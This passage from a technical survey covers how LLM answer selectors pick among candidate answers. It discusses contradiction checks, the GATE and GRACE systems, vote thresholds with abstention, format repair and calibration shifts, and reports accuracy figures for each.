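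The models tended to say yes too often, which made contradictions common and made the check look more effective than it was. After Gorbett and colleagues adjusted for this, the check found 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' direct answers, depending on the dataset. It works worst on judges that have learned to answer opposite claims consistently, because their remaining errors seldom produce a contradiction. The check also requires each claim to be paired with its real opposite. If both claims in a pair are true, judges that correctly accept both will appear to be wrong.

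When two candidates can't both be right, a selector could check whether its judges accept both when they see them separately. If they do, the selector shouldn't treat their agreement on either one as evidence that it's correct. It could instead compare the candidates directly or send the question to a person.

To find errors that produce no contradiction, Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on the models' internal activity to pick out the false claims among those both models had accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on the datasets used in training but only about 0.65 on new ones. A detector that used only one model's activity did just as well, so the useful signs of error were present in each model separately, and combining the two added no information.

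## Selectors in data question-answering systems: evidence, format and refusing to choose

A data question-answering system turns a question into a database query or a short program, runs it and returns the result. Attempts at the same question often produce different results because the question or the data can be read in several ways. A selector can use each attempt's code and output, which gives it more evidence than a chat reply would. But a program that runs without errors may still answer the wrong question.

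### GATE: a complete selector in one prompt

*Bootstrapping Semantic Layer from Execution for Text-to-SQL* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) presents GATE, which is designed for databases with poorly documented conventions. In one example, a user asks how many sprint races were won by at least five seconds. The "final_time" column lists the winner's full time (25:38.426) but the runner-up's gap to the winner (+1.430). GATE runs small test queries to find such conventions before writing the final query. It stores what it finds and follows several lines of work, which produce several candidate answers.

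A single call to GPT-5.4-mini then picks one. The prompt contains the question and up to ten different answers. With each answer, the model sees a summary of the queries and results behind it (the evidence), the number of paths that led to it (the frequency) and the number of steps taken. The prompt gives three rules for choosing:

- Prefer answers with stronger evidence, and query results over inferences.
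- Treat a higher frequency as a good sign, but not as decisive.
- Prefer a more complete answer to a partial one.

The model must reply with the number of its choice, or with 0 if no candidate is reliable enough. If the program can't read the reply, GATE returns the first candidate.

All three rules are sensible, but each can favour a wrong answer. An answer can be based on a real query result even when the query looked in the wrong place. For one hospital question about eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, the database had two plausible laboratory measurements that implied different peak dates. A real query result would support either date.

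Frequency is weaker evidence than it looks because GATE's paths share findings. Plans reused 97.8% of the stored findings, so one wrong finding could lead several paths to the same wrong answer. This should be rare, since a manual check found only five incorrect summaries among 912. The program can also undercount an answer's frequency, because it merges two answers only if their first 200 characters match, ignoring capitalization. For example, it would count "2020-01-15" and "Jan 15, 2020" as different answers.

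A selector that prefers complete answers can favor a list that contains wrong items along with the right one. The test scores may not fully reflect these errors, because the grading instructions for the hospital questions accept a response that mentions the correct information anywhere.

If the model replied in words that no candidate was reliable, the program would find no number and arbitrarily return the first candidate instead of treating the reply as an abstention.

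Lee and colleagues compared GATE with ReAct on 47 questions that medical professionals wrote about real hospital data. ReAct is a standard method in which an agent alternates between reasoning and running queries. The same selector chose among six ReAct attempts.

| Method | Accuracy | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, one attempt | 42.9% | 6.3 |
| ReAct, six attempts and the selector | 51.1% | 39.1 |
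| GATE | 55.2% | 36.0 |

Repeating a simpler method and selecting an answer therefore achieved two thirds of GATE's lead over a single attempt. The other 4.1 points amount to about two questions. Part of that difference may also come from the selector, because its prompt for the ReAct answers left out the evidence. GATE also beat its best rival on two other benchmarks, by 2.2 and 4.9 points. These results compare whole systems, so they don't show how often the selector chose a correct candidate when there was one.

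### GRACE: rejecting every candidate

GATE's selector can abstain, but it can't ask for better candidates. Picariello, Cipolla and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, describe a system that can. It answers questions about a table by having several agents write and run Python programs:

1. Each program must return its result as a table in a fixed format. An agent whose program fails can repair it before selection begins.
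2. A judge compares the candidates in pairs, listing concrete defects in both, until two remain.
3. Another judge, called the guardrail, reads the code and results of these finalists. It either selects one or rejects the whole pool and explains what went wrong.
4. After a rejection, the agents try again at a higher temperature, with feedback on their earlier programs. Each new program must include an extra check that addresses the cause of the failure.

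If the system runs out of retries, it gives the user a failure report instead of an answer. With four agents, the guardrail receives only two of the candidates it rejects, so it may discard a correct one that had already lost in the tournament.

Picariello and colleagues tested GRACE with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 246 data-analysis questions. Accuracy rose from 39.0% for one attempt without retries to 70.7% for two agents with up to four retries. To examine the selector separately, they ran four agents with up to four retries and graded every candidate. Retries led to further selections, so the 246 questions produced 263 decisions.

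| | Correct candidate chosen | Wrong candidate chosen | All rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correct candidate was present | 176 | 17 | 11 | 204 |
| Every candidate was wrong | 0 | 53 | 6 | 59 |

The selector was right in 66.9% of decisions. A majority vote over the same candidates was right in 63.1%, and a random pick in 62.9%.

### Why 86.3% conversion is only a four-point gain

The selector chose a correct candidate in 176 of the 204 decisions where it could, a conversion of 86.3%. That sounds impressive, but a random pick would have achieved about 81%. The average pool had 3.66 valid candidates, of which 2.32 were correct, so most picks were safe. Picariello and colleagues describe the selector as 86% of the way to the oracle, which measures its progress from zero. Measured from random choice, the recovery is

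$$\frac{66.9 - 62.9}{77.6 - 62.9} \approx 27\%$$

The majority vote did no better than guessing because in 63.9% of decisions no two results matched, even though most candidates were correct. The program treated two results as equal only if they had the same type, shape, columns and preview, so two tables with the same correct number under different column headings would count as different answers. The selector's 3.8-point lead over voting is statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.3), but the vote usually had no matching results to count.

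### What rejection and retry add

The guardrail was poor at detecting pools in which every candidate was wrong. It rejected only six of these 59 pools, and it also rejected 11 pools that contained a correct answer, so about two thirds of its rejections were unnecessary.

GRACE eventually answered all 246 questions in this run. Its 263 decisions included 17 rejections, and 176 of the 246 accepted answers (71.5%) were correct. Almost half of the questions with a rejection ended with a correct answer, but this rarely happened when the rejected pool had contained no correct candidate. Rejection therefore added little here, since at most about eight questions benefited and some of those needed no retry.

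Retries helped a single agent much more than they helped four agents. Allowing up to four retries raised the single agent's accuracy from 39.0% to 66.7%, while accuracy with four agents rose from 61.8% to 68.3%. The single agent with retries used only about 1.1 times as many tokens as one attempt, so retrying is a low-token alternative to running several agents.

The 39.0% baseline is oddly low, since a random candidate in the four-agent run was right 62.9% of the time. The baseline may be low because a rejected answer scores zero when no retry is allowed. Whatever the cause, most of the main reported improvement can't come from choosing well among candidates.

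### Voting with an abstention threshold

Picariello and colleagues treat abstention as something that voting lacks, but a vote can also abstain if it requires a minimum number of matching answers. Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles*, analyse this rule. If no answer gets at least k of the n votes, the system returns none. They track three quantities:

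- Yield is the share of questions that get an answer.
- Trust is the share of those answers that are correct.
- Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, so an abstention counts as a failure.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions five times each. The leading answer gets five votes on 40 questions and is right on 38 of them. It gets four votes on 20 questions (16 right), three votes on 20 (11 right) and two votes on 20 (7 right).

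| Votes required | Yield | Accuracy | Trust | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 72% | 72% | 44 |
| 3 | 80% | 65% | 81% | 50 |
| 4 | 60% | 54% | 90% | 48 |
| 5 | 40% | 38% | 95% | 36 |

A higher threshold can never raise accuracy, because it only withdraws answers. It raises trust here because the answers it withdraws are wrong more often than those it keeps. The best threshold depends on how harmful a mistake is. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, a threshold of three votes is best, because answers with three votes are right 55% of the time and answers with two are right 35%. If a wrong answer does five times as much harm, an answer needs at least a 5/6 chance of being right to be worth giving, and only unanimous answers reach that.

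No threshold removes the two unanimous wrong answers. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues describe such questions with two numbers. Bewilderment, η, is the chance that a vote goes to a scattered wrong answer. Deceptiveness, δ, is the chance that any other vote goes to the most tempting wrong answer instead of the correct one:

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-\eta)(1-\delta), \qquad P(\text{tempting}) = (1-\eta)\,\delta$$

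With enough votes, the more likely of these two answers wins, so the correct answer wins only if δ is below one half. If η is 0.1 and δ is 2/3, each vote is correct with probability 0.3 and goes to the tempting answer with probability 0.6. A unanimous vote of five is then 2⁵ = 32 times as likely to be for the tempting answer as for the correct one. On such a question, a stricter threshold makes the accepted answers less likely to be correct.

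Evidently, not all the questions in their tests were like that. When 50 copies of Llama 3 70B multiplied numbers without showing their work, stricter thresholds raised trust from 0.61 to 0.88. They also had Llama 3 8B extract three heart measurements from 500 clinical reports. For the severity of mitral regurgitation, a leaking heart valve, trust rose from 0.70 to 0.93, while voting raised accuracy from 0.70 to at most 0.74. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues describe the loss of yield as relatively modest. These models are old, but the method requires only answers that a program can compare.

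That requirement would rule it out for GRACE's tables. If GRACE required two matching results, it would abstain in 63.9% of decisions, although most of its candidates are correct.

### Correct answers that the selector can't read

Format can also hide a correct answer from the selector completely. Ma and colleagues call a question selectable if at least one candidate gives a correct answer in the required form, a program can read that answer, and the candidate's text contains no debris such as leftover instructions. Their repair step runs between the model and an unchanged selector. It completes unfinished solutions, converts answers to the required number or letter, and removes debris and duplicates. The small Qwen3-1.7B model wrote the candidates, and a trained verifier chose among them.

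| Benchmark | Coverage | Conversion | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48.8% → 63.9% | 58.9% → 56.8% | 28.7% → 36.3% |
| Competition mathematics | 32.1% → 44.4% | 47.3% → 58.1% | 15.2% → 25.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 40.7% → 47.7% | 58.0% → 47.8% | 23.6% → 22.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 19.2% → 45.5% | 29.0% → 42.2% | 5.6% → 19.2% |

The gain is largest on GPQA Diamond, but its questions have four options, so random guessing would get 25%. Accuracy was as low as 5.6% only because many candidates contained no readable answer letter. The repair recovered much of that loss, but this is not evidence that the model could answer the questions. Even after the repair, coverage was 45.5%, about what two random guesses per question would achieve (44%). Adding candidates from the larger Qwen3-8B raised accuracy to 25.8%, still no better than guessing.

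On MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, the repair added correct candidates, but accuracy fell slightly because the selector chose a correct one less often. The case from the first section, in which one correct J lost to three As, comes from this benchmark. The program could read that J, so this is not strictly a case of an unreadable correct answer. But if the three candidates that stayed unreadable after repair had also been J, J would have won four votes to three.

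The program that extracts the answers can matter more than the selector. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy was 1.0% when the program looked for numbers in the candidates and 23.6% when it looked for letters, as the benchmark requires. A trained selector can also be sensitive to wording unrelated to the solution. Changing only the marker before the final answer altered 9.9% of the eligible choices on MMLU-Pro, though overall accuracy hardly changed. Anyone who controls part of a candidate's text can also word it to sway a selector.

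Preventing format errors worked better than repairing them. Constrained decoding prevents them by limiting the model to tokens that keep its answer in a permitted form. In a fresh comparison on GPQA Diamond, constrained decoding scored 29.8%, compared with 23.2% for repair and 28.8% for both together. With 198 questions, 29.8% is not clearly better than guessing. On a sample of 512 MMLU-Pro questions, constrained decoding beat repair by only one point.

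### A trained selector outside its training data

A selector that learns from examples can fail on new kinds of questions even when its candidates are good. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) built such a selector for systems that must choose between retrieved facts and the model's own knowledge, as TrustMargin does. Their model writes notes on what it knows, then reads the notes and the retrieved facts, states what each source supports, and gives its own conclusion. A small classifier estimates the probability that each candidate is correct. The system returns the most probable candidate if its probability is above one half and otherwise abstains. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining scores zero.

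The first selectors learned from questions about one missing fact, such as who advised a certain scientist. For such questions, a name in the model's notes is often the answer, so the selectors could choose these names too. Pham and Tran then tested them on 2,432 questions from Mintaka, which also include comparisons, counting and multi-step questions. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the selector scored 26.4, while the conclusion the model had already written would have scored 44.2.

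For 493 of these questions, the selector chose a name from the notes, and it was right on 14.6% of them. When asked about an author who had piloted steamboats, it answered "Mississippi River". When Pham and Tran removed these names from the candidates and required an answer to every question, the score rose from 23.9 to 46.5 without any retraining.

Lenient training labels caused another failure. They counted an answer as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in it, so the selector learned to prefer long candidates that listed several names. On the benchmark Pham and Tran built for this work, it scored 48.9 under the same lenient rule but 19.2 under strict matching, while other methods lost only a few points. Of the selector's answers counted as correct, 435 had more than six words, compared with 32 for a model that read the facts and answered directly. GATE's preference for more complete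 answers carries a similar risk.

Pham and Tran shortened every candidate to a single answer, made the labels strict and added more question types to the training data. With short candidates, the strictness of the labels mattered much less. Going back to lenient labels didn't lower the score with Qwen and lowered it by 1.4 points with Llama 3.1 8B. On new questions of the added types, retraining raised the score with Qwen from −8.5 to 2.7. The selector therefore stopped doing harm on these questions, but it wasn't useful, since simply reading the facts and answering scored slightly higher, at 4.0.

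One kind of change needs no retraining. If the retrieved facts are right more or less often than in training, a user can enter the new share π in place of the training share π₀, and the system adjusts the odds of every candidate that comes from those facts:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}$$

Suppose the facts were right 25% of the time in training and are right 75% of the time in use. The odds then rise ninefold, so a candidate's probability goes from 40% to 86%, and the system returns it instead of abstaining. TrustMargin, by contrast, uses the same threshold however reliable the documents are. On Pham and Tran's own benchmark, where the facts were right 25% of the time in both training and use, their system scored 45.3 with Qwen, and the best rival scored 29.4.

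The formula is exact only if the original probabilities are calibrated and nothing else has changed. ClashEval, another benchmark, uses prose passages instead of separate facts, and 89% of its passages contain deliberate errors. With Llama, the selector gave an average probability of 49% to answers that were right 18% of the time. Entering the true share of correct passages into the formula lowered the calibration error only from 0.35 to 0.31. The error was about 0.05 on the benchmark the selector was trained for.

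At its original setting, the system scored −29.1 with Llama. A method that ignored the passages and abstained on 62% of the questions scored −9.5, though it scored 53.9 points lower than the system on unaltered passages. With Qwen, the system beat ten of eleven rivals and tied with the other. Answering only when the estimated probability was above one half scored 1.3 to 34.6 points higher than always answering, depending on the model and setting, even with poor calibration.
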